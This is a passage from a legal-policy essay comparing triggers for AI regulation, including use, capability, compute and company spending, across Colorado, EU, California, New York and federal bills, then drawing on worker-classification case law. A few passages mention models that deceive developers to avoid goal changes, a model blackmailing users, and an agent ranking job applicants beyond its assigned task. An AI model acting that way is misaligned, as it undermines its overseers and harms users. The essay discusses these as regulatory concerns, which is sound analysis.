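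In the hiring example, the employer is a deployer whether it builds the tool, buys it, commissions it or adapts an open model. The applicant with a gap in her work history has the same rights in each case. The employer must tell her about the software and, within 30 days of rejecting her, explain the part it played. She can correct wrong data and ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Supporters of use triggers want this result, but her rights may not help her much. Her data correctly shows the gap, so she has nothing to correct, and the employer doesn't have to test whether its software treats such gaps fairly.

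Colorado also deals with the breadth problem by listing exclusions. Advertising is one of them, so posting a job on social media would not trigger the law, even if the platform showed an advert for warehouse jobs mostly to men. Other discrimination laws might still apply. A narrower list of decisions makes the law cheaper and more predictable, but leaves out some harms.

The law is broader in one respect. Marmor and colleagues note that it no longer requires software to infer anything from its inputs. A program could qualify even if it only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range, as an online form does when it rejects anyone with less than two years' experience. It is therefore harder to avoid triggering the law by replacing a machine-learning model with fixed rules.

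Some of the boundaries still depend on form. The employment category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. A delivery platform that uses software to choose among self-employed couriers might therefore fall outside it, which gives companies another reason to call workers self-employed. Developers must supply documentation only if they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for consequential decisions, or did something similar. But the law voids contract clauses that would make a developer or deployer pay for the other's unlawful discrimination.

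Companies are already disputing what "materially influence" means. The state's attorney general issued draft rules in October 2026 that include a presumption about when software has this effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption that stays closer to the statute. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. Companies can still argue about how much the software influenced a decision, even though a trigger based on use does not depend on the company's name.

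### Assistants and agents with no fixed use

Unlike a hiring tool, a general-purpose assistant has no single obvious use. Schnurr describes a company that licenses such an assistant for all its employees, including those in HR. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs, and others ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees.

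Schnurr finds it unclear whether these uses change the system's intended purpose to recruitment. If they do, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the EU Act. The same problem arises at a university where teaching staff use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark students' answers against those solutions by hand. A low threshold for such a change could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers, with duties designed for companies that sell high-risk products.

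Colorado's law doesn't cover summarising or organising information for a human reviewer, provided that the system produces no ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The law probably doesn't apply when an HR employee asks for a summary of each CV, but it probably does when the employee asks which three candidates are strongest and interviews those three. The distinction is sensible, but it means that whether the law applies depends on what an employee types, and the employer may never find out.

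The statute also excludes technology that answers questions or generates content in natural language. This exclusion applies if nobody contracted, marketed, configured or intended the technology for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. A vendor can easily write such a policy. An HR manager who deliberately uses the technology to rank applicants would arguably defeat the exclusion, because the statute refers to the intentions of "a person", not only the vendor's, but it would be better if the statute settled this explicitly.

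Under a foreseeable-use standard, a vendor would have duties for any use that a reasonable company in its position would expect, even if its terms forbade that use. A company that sells an assistant to whole organisations can expect HR staff to try it on CVs, so it could at least test how the assistant compares candidates and publish the results. But almost any office task is foreseeable for a general-purpose assistant, so the standard would need to be limited to a list of specified decisions. Colorado, by contrast, generally protects developers from liability when customers use a system in ways the developer did not intend or market.

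Agents make the problem harder because they can take on uses that nobody chose. In another of Schnurr's cases, the provider adds planning and the ability to use external tools, and a company connects the system to its internal software. The agent might then start doing work that contributes to a high-risk purpose nobody deployed it for. Suppose a manager asks it to clear a backlog of emails that includes job applications, and it sorts the applicants and drafts rejections for the weakest. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour.

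A trigger based on actual use, like Colorado's, works better for the agent because the law could apply if the agent's ranking influences who gets an interview, whatever the manager intended. But an employer that doesn't know about the ranking is unlikely to tell applicants about it. To carry out its duties, the employer would first have to restrict which files and tools the agent can reach, and keep records of what it does. Those precautions have to be in place before the agent starts being used in hiring, so the duty to take them needs a different trigger.

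Capability triggers remove the need to identify a system's purpose, but they depend on knowing what the system can do, which changes with the tools available to it. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that certification before release would require predicting every task, tool and context, and questions whether anyone could foresee what a system might do with a tool that did not yet exist. It recommends continuous evaluation in real-world use. This seems right for agents, but it would make a law less predictable, because an update to someone else's software could bring a system under new duties.

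### The incentive not to test

Under a capability trigger, a law applies once a model can do something dangerous, so a developer that never checks has no evidence that the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating or disclosing what their models can do. Less investigation and disclosure would leave the public less informed about the risks of the most advanced AI, because it currently relies on large developers for much of what it knows about them.

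Suppose a law applies to models with a certain capability, and complying would cost a developer $20 million. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model has the capability. If it tests the model and obeys the law, its expected cost is $10 million plus the cost of the test. If it doesn't test, it pays nothing unless someone else discovers the capability. The developer might still test for commercial or ethical reasons, but the law gives it a financial reason not to.

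A rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the affected party disproves it, reverses the incentive. If the law presumes that the model has the capability, the developer pays $20 million unless it can show otherwise, so testing could save it $10 million on average. The EU Act's presumption about models above its compute threshold works partly like this. Maldonado notes that a developer can rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

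A developer that benefits when its model scores poorly has a reason to test badly. It might ask the dangerous questions clumsily, or withhold the tools the model needs to answer them. The law would therefore need outside testers, or at least rules on how much effort developers must put into testing.

Legislators could instead require testing, so that developers couldn't avoid a duty by choosing not to test. They would then have to say who must test, and that could hardly depend on the capability the test is meant to reveal. Compute and spending are the obvious alternatives, so a practical capability trigger would probably need one of them as a first stage. Legislators could also base the duty on what a developer should reasonably have expected, as the May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 did. A developer couldn't then escape the duty by remaining ignorant, but a regulator would have to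 show what the developer ought to have known.

None of these replies settles which capabilities matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite preliminary experiments suggesting that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed in training, and note that researchers dispute how far this predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. They accept that a trigger could refer directly to a dangerous property if models clearly showed one. For now, they argue, the law should help people discover such properties, so it makes little sense for it to apply only after someone has identified them.

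### Dangers that arise in training

The remaining objection applies mainly to triggers based on use. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive people, would arise while a developer was training the model. An employer who later used the model to read CVs would have little ability to detect that tendency. If the model tried to blackmail or defraud its users, the users would be the victims, so giving them the duty to prevent it would make little sense.

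The developer is also the only party that can take many of the precautions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities and researching how to keep models under control. Ball argues that even well-designed use-based rules would not be enough for frontier AI, though he does not reject them.

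Capability triggers work better because a developer can test a partly trained model at intervals, and the law could require the developer to stop training or add safeguards if a test found something dangerous. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that capabilities are hardest to establish during training, and some may be indeterminate until training ends or even later. Passing a test halfway through would therefore be weak evidence that the finished model is safe, though failing one would still be useful evidence of danger.

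Supporters of use triggers could reply that training a powerful model is itself conduct by an organisation, so the law could regulate it directly. This is reasonable, but "function" then means the actor's conduct, and the law would need a way to distinguish a risky training run from a student's project. Frazier and Reddie allow that compute could be a reason here to look more closely at a model's training data and intended uses.

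A better reply is that use triggers don't have to cover everything. Maldonado wants frontier laws to deal with catastrophic risks and a separate layer of laws, like Colorado's, to deal with discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of data. Ball and Ramakrishnan's position is compatible with this, since they leave narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, outside their proposal and accept that some regulation of uses may be warranted. An employer's duty to tell applicants about its software can follow from using that software in hiring, but a duty to look for deception during training needs a trigger that applies before anyone knows what the model will do.

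## The case for duties on large developers as organisations

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law on frontier AI should apply to an organisation because of its size, and should then cover all its risky activities. Their reason is that a company's research budget exists before anyone knows what its next model will do. They would keep some rules about particular models and uses, but a model's properties would not decide which companies the law covers. Most frontier proposals do decide coverage by a model's properties, usually its training compute, so Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case with that approach.

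### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

No research shows that models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 1047 are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use proxies, but they object that this one is becoming less accurate.

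Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the month the governor vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. o1 did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many of them at those tasks, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

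Models like o1 also improve when they have longer to work on a question. A threshold for training compute does not count the computing power used at that stage, called inference compute. A company could therefore pay for more inference compute to make the same model more capable, without changing the company's legal position.

Training compute is also getting harder to count. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, developers used roughly 99% of it in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. By mid-2025 observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% and expected the share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would have to answer:

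- Does the compute that a developer uses to generate artificial training data count?
- If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it become training compute?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law cover a cheaper model built on that design?

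A developer might use 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 3 × 10^25 to generate some of the training data. One state might count both and cover the model, while another might count only the training run and exempt it. Regulators would have to audit training practices to catch developers that arranged their work to avoid whichever rule applied.

Better drafting can answer part of this objection. Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" to mean the compute spent before reinforcement learning and other later stages. SB 53, which California enacted two months after their paper, counts those stages too, so a developer can't avoid the law's duties by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But it doesn't count inference compute, and a developer whose method produces large gains from little training would still not be covered.

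They also concede that the most powerful models will probably pass any fixed compute threshold within a few years. The law would then cover those models, along with a growing number of older or weaker ones that take up regulators' time. A regulator could keep raising the threshold, but to do so it would need to know how much compute a dangerous model requires, and the threshold was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

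### Risks that no model test would find

Even tests that perfectly measured each model's danger would miss some of what can go wrong inside a developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly, so that a foreign adversary steals it and builds advanced models of its own. They imagine another that fails to vet its staff, so that an insider sabotages the systems that keep its models safe. A developer might also quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures.

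A legislature that tried to list the algorithms that need protection would struggle to describe them in advance, and an adversary might use the list to choose what to steal.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent that has no secret data about making biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. If the agent can query the weaker model, the combination could be far more dangerous than either alone. A law with a threshold for each model might cover only the agent, even though the risk depends on whether the developer keeps the two apart. Similarly, hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model without any of them reaching the threshold.

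Most of these examples bear more on what the duties should require than on what should trigger them. A statute could require any company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP to guard its secrets, vet its staff and control how its models interact. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a possible intermediate step towards a trigger based fully on the organisation. Such a law would still miss a developer that relied entirely on small models. The case for replacing the compute trigger is therefore narrower than the case for duties that cover the whole organisation.

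Organisation-wide duties avoid the drafting problem of defining a "new" model. Developers often fine-tune, combine or add software to existing models, so a law that requires a safety report for each new model has to specify which changes count. If the definition includes every small adjustment, developers will file too many reports, but a narrower one may miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a developer instead report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying. It would also report major decisions between those dates, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

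### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger applies to anyone who "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on covered research and development, or plans to do so in the current year. Covered work means developing or training advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the stated or foreseeable aim of giving them general abilities that match or exceed those of a typical human. They offer this trigger as an illustration and would also consider a different amount, or a test that counts only spending on compute.

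They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates because frontier companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. By their count, the United States had five to ten such companies in 2025. Legislators without technical training can follow a company's budget more easily than the latest training method. A high threshold also spares startups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on a few developers.

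Supporters of these duties compare them with bank regulation, because a bank's riskiness depends on how the whole firm operates. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, usually can't make a drug more dangerous after shipping it. An AI developer is more like a bank in this respect, because an update or a security failure can make a widely used system unsafe overnight.

But spending is also a proxy, and some of the same trends weaken it. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the company will probably need less money too. Spending should still be a more reliable proxy than training compute because it includes the cost of synthetic data, failed runs and researchers' salaries, so a developer that moves its budget from one to another remains covered.

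It can also be unclear whether a company meets the $1 billion threshold. Suppose a technology company spends $1.3 billion a year on AI research, including $400 million on systems that recommend videos. If the $400 million doesn't count as covered work, the company falls below the threshold. Whether it counts depends on what the researchers were foreseeably trying to build, which is a standard in Kaplow's sense rather than a rule. Last year's spending may appear in audited accounts, but a plan to spend more this year may be known only inside the company.

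### Splitting a developer into subsidiaries

A group that spends $1.2 billion a year could divide its research among three subsidiaries, each spending $400 million. The sample language refers to what "an individual or entity" has spent, so on a literal reading no company in the group would be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection and reply that the law already has ways to deal with it:

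- **Veil piercing** allows a court to hold a company's owners responsible for its debts if they have abused its separate legal existence.
- **The integrated-enterprise test** in labour law treats nominally separate companies as one employer when they share operations, management, ownership and control of labour relations.
- **Common-control tests** in banking law treat one company as controlling another if, for example, it holds 25% of a class of voting shares or has a controlling influence over management.

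They argue that these techniques would work even better for frontier AI because there are so few developers that an attempt at evasion would be obvious.

Veil piercing is the weakest of the three. One case cited for it is *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), in which a man injured by a New York taxi sued the owner of a business divided among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that dividing the business was not enough to make the owner personally liable, though it let the injured man amend his claim. Veil piercing also mainly settles who pays after something goes wrong, whereas a safety law must establish who has duties beforehand.

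The integrated-enterprise test is closer to what a size trigger needs. In a 1965 Supreme Court case, a radio station in Mobile, Alabama, was too small on its own to meet the federal labour board's revenue threshold. The Court treated the station and others under the same ownership as a single employer, whose combined revenue met the threshold.

A legislature can avoid much of this litigation if the statute counts companies under common control as one group. The three subsidiaries' spending then adds up to $1.2 billion, and nobody has to prove why the parent created them.

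Partnerships are harder to judge. A cloud company might pay for an independent laboratory's computing in return for a 20% stake and early access to its models. The law would combine their spending only if the cloud company had a controlling influence over the laboratory. Such a deal could make commercial sense even if there were no safety law, so having only a few developers to watch would not make evasion easier to recognise.

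### Capability that spreads beyond large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more troubled by the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, duties on the biggest spenders would not address most of the danger. They reply that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks, such as sophisticated deception by the most capable agents, and that governments would need to understand those risks. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else.

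They think a lower size threshold might work if only a manageable number of companies had the dangerous capability, but they doubt the number would stay manageable. They also think strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Of these options, they are most confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

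By December 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones. This makes the concession more serious. Suppose a large American developer discovers in March that its model can help with a dangerous task and adds safeguards. If the gap is eight months, people could download a comparable model in November and train away any safeguards it came with.

The American developer's duties would still be useful in this example. If the developer had to report the discovery, the government and companies would have eight months to prepare. But this early warning would help only if somebody acted on it.

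Lowering the spending threshold would do little about this. The company that publishes an open-weight model may not be small, and an American regulator may have little practical power over a company in China, whatever its budget. The regulator would have even less power over people who had already downloaded the model. Regulators can use a size trigger to identify which domestic companies to watch at the frontier, but they would need other rules to control what happens to published weights.

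### What California and New York chose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses thresholds for both training compute and company revenue. It defines a frontier model as a foundation (general-purpose) model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

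An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner, directly or through other companies. A company can't avoid the duties by moving its research team into a subsidiary with no sales, because the parent's revenue still counts.

All frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks.

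New York first measured a developer's size by its spending on compute. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and the same rule that affiliates' revenue counts. Both states use revenue only to identify the large developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

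Revenue is easier to verify than spending on a particular kind of research, but it is a poorer guide to what a company might build. A startup could raise $3 billion from investors, spend it all on training and have nothing to sell. In California and New York, it would have only the lighter duties of a frontier developer. In those states, a retailer with large sales would have the heavier duties if it trained one model just above the compute threshold, even if AI was a minor part of its business. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the startup fully once it spent more than $1 billion in a year.

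A startup that can spend $3 billion on training can also pay for a safety framework, even if it has little revenue. Some defend revenue thresholds as a measure of whether a company can afford to comply, which is reasonable for a small firm with a tight budget but not for a startup with that much to spend.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three serious federal bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. An earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, could have displaced the state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Without such a provision, a company may have to check its status separately under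 federal and state definitions, the patchwork that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that earlier proposal. FPF notes that the draft required more than $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer at all. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the version introduced in July, dropped that condition for the lowest tier and added a spending test to the higher ones:

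| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

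Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. Licensed outside organisations would also assess whether very large developers were managing catastrophic risks adequately. Targeted News Service reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's original sponsors, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, so the July definitions are not final.

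The July bill guards against the accounting tricks that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss. It adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own, and it counts spending regardless of how the company treats it in its accounts or tax returns. The 36-month total is recalculated every month, so delaying a payment from December to January achieves little. The spending threshold of $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, which is also lower than in their sample.

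However, a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests. The startup with $3 billion in investment and no sales would again have only the duties of an ordinary frontier developer. It could become a large developer soon after it started selling a product, but by then it might have spent years training powerful models for its own use.

Read literally, the bill's definition of an affiliate also leaves out a parent that owns a subsidiary directly. The definition refers to an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that has a similar relationship through that intermediary. A court would probably reject a reading that defeats the rule's purpose, but California's wording avoids the argument by including direct control.

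The aggregation rule doesn't expressly apply to compute either. Suppose one subsidiary uses 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model, and a sister company then uses 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The model's total could reach 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold, but each subsidiary could argue that it had not used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The bill also covers any entity that "initiated the training", so a parent that planned both stages would have a weak case for saying it wasn't covered. Counting affiliates' compute together would still be simpler.

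The rule for updating the thresholds could create a larger problem. The regulator would review them at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but could only raise them. If better algorithms made it possible to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. Raising the dollar thresholds with inflation makes sense, but there is less reason to stop the regulator from lowering the compute threshold.

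Under the bill, the regulator must still decide when a model has changed enough to need another disclosure, by defining a "substantial modification" within 180 days of enactment. Basing the trigger partly on an organisation's size therefore doesn't remove this difficulty if the duties still apply model by model.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this is a licensing system, so the immediate trigger is a combination of conduct (releasing a model) and how advanced the model is. They mention no compute, revenue or spending threshold, and no rule on affiliates.

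An affiliate rule matters less if every release of an advanced model needs a licence, because whichever subsidiary released the model would need approval, however many the group created. The rule would become important if the requirement applied only to companies above a certain size. A licence for releases could miss a model that a company used only in-house, the gap that Kwon and Casper identified in other laws.

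Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, though most of its measures would not apply for 18 months. The Act was still a discussion draft in early December. A press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to duties for "frontier labs" but gives no threshold for qualifying as one. Neither the release nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions whether affiliates would be counted together.

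The answer could matter a great deal for this bill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they use to develop frontier models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These duties apply to an organisation's whole research programme. If a limit on computing applied to each subsidiary separately, a developer that reached it could continue the same programme in a sister company.

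## Can courts look past labels? Evidence from worker classification

A developer that moves research into a sister company to escape a limit is using legal form to avoid a rule, as employers have done with their staff for decades. An employer must pay employees a minimum wage and overtime, and cover taxes and insurance for them, but it owes independent contractors almost none of this. Employers therefore have good reason to write contracts that make their workers look self-employed, and courts have developed several tests for deciding whether those workers really are.

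### Why the comparison fits, and where it fails

The California Supreme Court's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018) concerns a courier company that treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, then converted them all to contractors after managers concluded that this would save money. The drivers had to provide their own vehicles and pay for fuel, tolls and insurance. According to the lawsuit that followed, they went on doing essentially the same work in the same way.

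This is regulatory arbitrage in Fleischer's sense. The court notes that misclassifying employees as self-employed gives a company an unfair advantage over rivals that classify similar workers properly. A hiring-software vendor that avoided the cost of bias testing would have the same advantage over vendors that paid for it.

Worker classification is a weaker guide to enforcement. Charles Lee drove for Dynamex for 15 days and sued three months after he left. A driver knows how long he worked and what the company paid him, so he can tell that something may be wrong. A job applicant may never learn that software marked her down, and people exposed to a dangerous model may have no grounds to sue until it has harmed them. AI laws would therefore have to rely more on regulators than on private lawsuits.

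Late enforcement also does more damage in AI than in employment. A court can order an employer to pay overtime years after it was due, but it cannot undo a developer's failure to test a model before releasing it. In *Dynamex*, there was also no doubt about which company would owe the wages if the drivers won. In an AI case, a court that looked past the label might still have to decide whether the obligation fell on the model's developer, a software vendor or an employer.

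### The control test

Suppose a courier drives for Dynamex on the terms the court describes. He uses his own van, chooses which days to work and plans his own route, as long as he completes every delivery that day. He may turn down a delivery, but must do so promptly or pay for any loss to the company. He may hire a helper or drive for other firms, but does neither.

Dynamex finds the customers and sets the prices they pay. Its dispatchers decide which deliveries to offer each driver. The company generally expects drivers to wear its shirt, which they have to buy. It can end the arrangement on three days' notice without giving a reason.

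The control test comes from the common law and asks whether the hirer has the right to direct how the worker does the job. A householder asks a plumber to fix a tap and leaves the method to the plumber, whereas a restaurant can tell its cook how to make the sauce. For the courier, a court might ask:

1. Who decides when and how he works? Mostly he does, which suggests that he is a contractor.
2. Who decides what work he gets? The dispatchers do, although he can refuse it.
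3. Can the company dismiss him at will? It can, and courts often treat that power as a sign of control, because someone who could lose the work this week is likely to follow instructions.

The result is uncertain, and Dynamex would have a reasonable case. The problem with the test is that a company can give up control it doesn't need. Dynamex has little need to control the courier's route if the parcel arrives by evening. Letting him choose the route makes him look more independent, but he still relies on the company for all his work.

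### The economic reality test

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets the US federal minimum wage. It defines employing someone to include "to suffer or permit to work", which the US Supreme Court has interpreted as broader than the common law definition. Courts ask whether the worker depends on someone else's business for work or is in business for himself. The Department of Labor's proposed rule *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) traces this test to several cases from the 1940s.

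In *United States v. Silk* (1947), a social security case, the Supreme Court listed five relevant factors and added that none of them was decisive. It found that men who unloaded coal with simple tools were employees, while truck drivers who owned their trucks and hired their own helpers were contractors. The courier falls somewhere between them. Later courts usually added a sixth factor, about how the work fits into the hirer's business, and for the courier the six come out roughly like this:

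- **Control:** mixed, for the reasons above.
- **Profit or loss:** he can negotiate his rate, but otherwise he earns more mainly by making more deliveries, which suggests an employee.
- **Investment:** he paid for the van, which suggests a contractor.
- **Skill:** the job needs little specialised training, which suggests an employee.
- **Permanence:** the arrangement has no end date, which suggests an employee.
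- **Integration:** delivering parcels is what the company sells, which suggests an employee.

A court would probably find that the driver is an employee, but it would have to weigh the factors against each other. Under the same contract, he could well be a contractor if he had two helpers and delivered for three other firms. The group of drivers who sued Dynamex left out anyone who employed other drivers or also delivered for another company.

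Under the test, courts can also disregard a contract that points towards employment. In *Bartels v. Birmingham* (1947), the Supreme Court held that a dance hall's contractual right to control a band leader was not enough to make the hall his employer.

The drawback is that similar cases can come out differently. Two federal appeals courts applied the same six factors to pickle pickers. One decided in 1984 that the pickers were not employees, and the other decided in 1987 that they were. The pickers worked on different farms, so the facts may explain some of the difference. But in the second case Judge Frank Easterbrook, who agreed with the result, complained that without a rule for sorting the facts "we might as well examine the facts through a kaleidoscope".

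### California's ABC test

In *Dynamex*, the California Supreme Court adopted a stricter test for the state's rules on wages and hours. As the American Constitution Society's *All California Companies Should Mind Their ABCs in Classifying Workers* (2018) notes, 14 other jurisdictions already used a version of it. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of the following:

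- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** The worker is customarily engaged in an independent business of the same kind.

Dynamex could argue that it meets part A. It would fail B, because delivering parcels is its business. It would also fail C, because the courier has no customers of his own. An analysis by the California State Assembly explains that a company cannot satisfy C simply by labelling a worker a contractor. A company must meet all three parts to treat a worker as a contractor, so the courier is an employee.

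This test is much harder to escape by adjusting the details. If Dynamex stopped asking drivers to wear its shirts and encouraged them to find other customers, it would still be a delivery company. The company also bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced.

However, part B also covers people who really are in business for themselves. The Labor Department's proposal gives the example of a freelance journalist who submits an article to a newspaper every two or three weeks, and the newspaper may reject it. Under the federal test, the journalist's separation from the rest of the newspaper's production suggests he is a contractor. But under part B, the newspaper would struggle to show that writing articles is outside its usual business.

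California's legislature wrote the ABC test into statute through AB5, which took effect in 2020. AB5 exempted many occupations, and voters later exempted many app-based drivers through Proposition 22. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide to the state's employment law, shows that California courts were already looking past labels before *Dynamex*. In 2015, for example, an appeals court upheld a ruling that truck drivers classified as contractors were employees. The ABC test therefore helps mainly by making such cases easier to decide and putting the burden of proof on the company.

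Lee sued in April 2005, but the California Supreme Court didn't announce the test until 13 years later. Even then, the drivers had won only the right to sue as a group. The ruling also left an older multi-factor test in place for their claims about some business expenses, so the drivers faced two tests in one lawsuit.

### Why the contract was not the starting point in *Uber v. Aslam*

The UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021) involved more carefully drafted documents. Uber's written terms described drivers as independent businesses that contracted directly with passengers, with Uber's London company acting only as the drivers' agent. British law gives rights to the minimum wage and paid leave to "workers", a broader category than "employees".

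An earlier case, *Autoclenz v Belcher* (2011), allowed courts to disregard written terms that did not reflect the parties' "true agreement", as the UK Labour Law Blog (2021) explains. Under the contracts, car valeters did not have to accept work and could send substitutes, but a tribunal found that everyone expected them to turn up and do the work themselves.

Uber argued that its case was different because nothing its drivers did contradicted the documents. A dissenting judge in the Court of Appeal agreed. If they had been right, a company could have avoided the law by writing a contract that gave one plausible description of the facts.

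Lord Leggatt rejected this in the Supreme Court's judgment, which The National Archives publishes in full. The drivers were claiming rights that came from legislation, so the court first had to interpret the legislation. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Parliament passed these laws to protect people who depend on a business and have little power over their terms of work.
2. That same lack of power lets the business dictate the contract. Uber's lawyers wrote the terms, and drivers had to accept them to use the app.
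3. If courts started from the contract, Uber could in effect decide for itself whether the law applied to its drivers.

The court unanimously held that the drivers were workers. It looked at what Uber did, including setting the fares and penalising drivers who turned down too many trips. Lord Leggatt also relied on provisions that void any contract term meant to exclude or limit workers' statutory rights. He held that these provisions also cover indirect wording, so a clause denying that Uber controlled its drivers was as ineffective as one stating that they were not workers.

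Much of this reasoning would apply to AI. A rejected job applicant is not even a party to the contract between the employer and its software vendor, so there is less reason to let that contract determine her protection. A legislature could copy the provision on void terms, which would remove the doubt about contracts in the EU AI Act's rebranding rule.

But a court can only follow a law's purpose if it can identify one. Devereux Chambers' *What next for status after Uber* argues that the ruling left open what worker protection means in different contexts, such as unfair dismissal and collective bargaining, and predicts significant litigation over it. Many AI laws aim to encourage innovation as well as safety, so a company could appeal to innovation and a regulator to safety.

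### Australia's reversal

Australia's High Court took almost the opposite approach a year later. In *CFMMEU v Personnel Contracting* (2022), it held that when the parties have put their whole agreement into a valid written contract, a court should classify their relationship by the rights and duties in that contract, and generally not by how they behaved afterwards. The court still ignored the label, finding that a building labourer whose contract called him self-employed was an employee because the contract gave the labour-hire company control over his work.

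The court decided *ZG Operations v Jamsek* on the same day. Two truck drivers had worked for essentially the same business for nearly 40 years, at first as employees. In the 1980s the company told them it would keep using them only if they bought their trucks and became contractors. They set up partnerships with their wives, and the company contracted with the partnerships. A lower court had looked at the whole relationship and found the men were employees, but the High Court held that they were not.

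These cases show that a court can ignore a label without looking at what happens in practice. Under the High Court's approach, calling a labourer self-employed achieves nothing, but a company that writes the right terms has a good chance of avoiding an employer's duties. An AI law that required courts to disregard titles such as "provider" but rely on the rest of the contract would have the same weakness.

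In 2024, Australia's Parliament changed the law to require courts to determine the "real substance, practical reality and true nature" of the relationship, and to consider how the parties carry out the contract as well as its terms. The two truck drivers might still be contractors under this test, since they owned their trucks and ran partnerships, but a court would have to look at their decades of work before deciding. The episode suggests that a legislature that wants a test of substance should write it into the statute, because judges can abandon a test they developed themselves.

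### How common misclassification is

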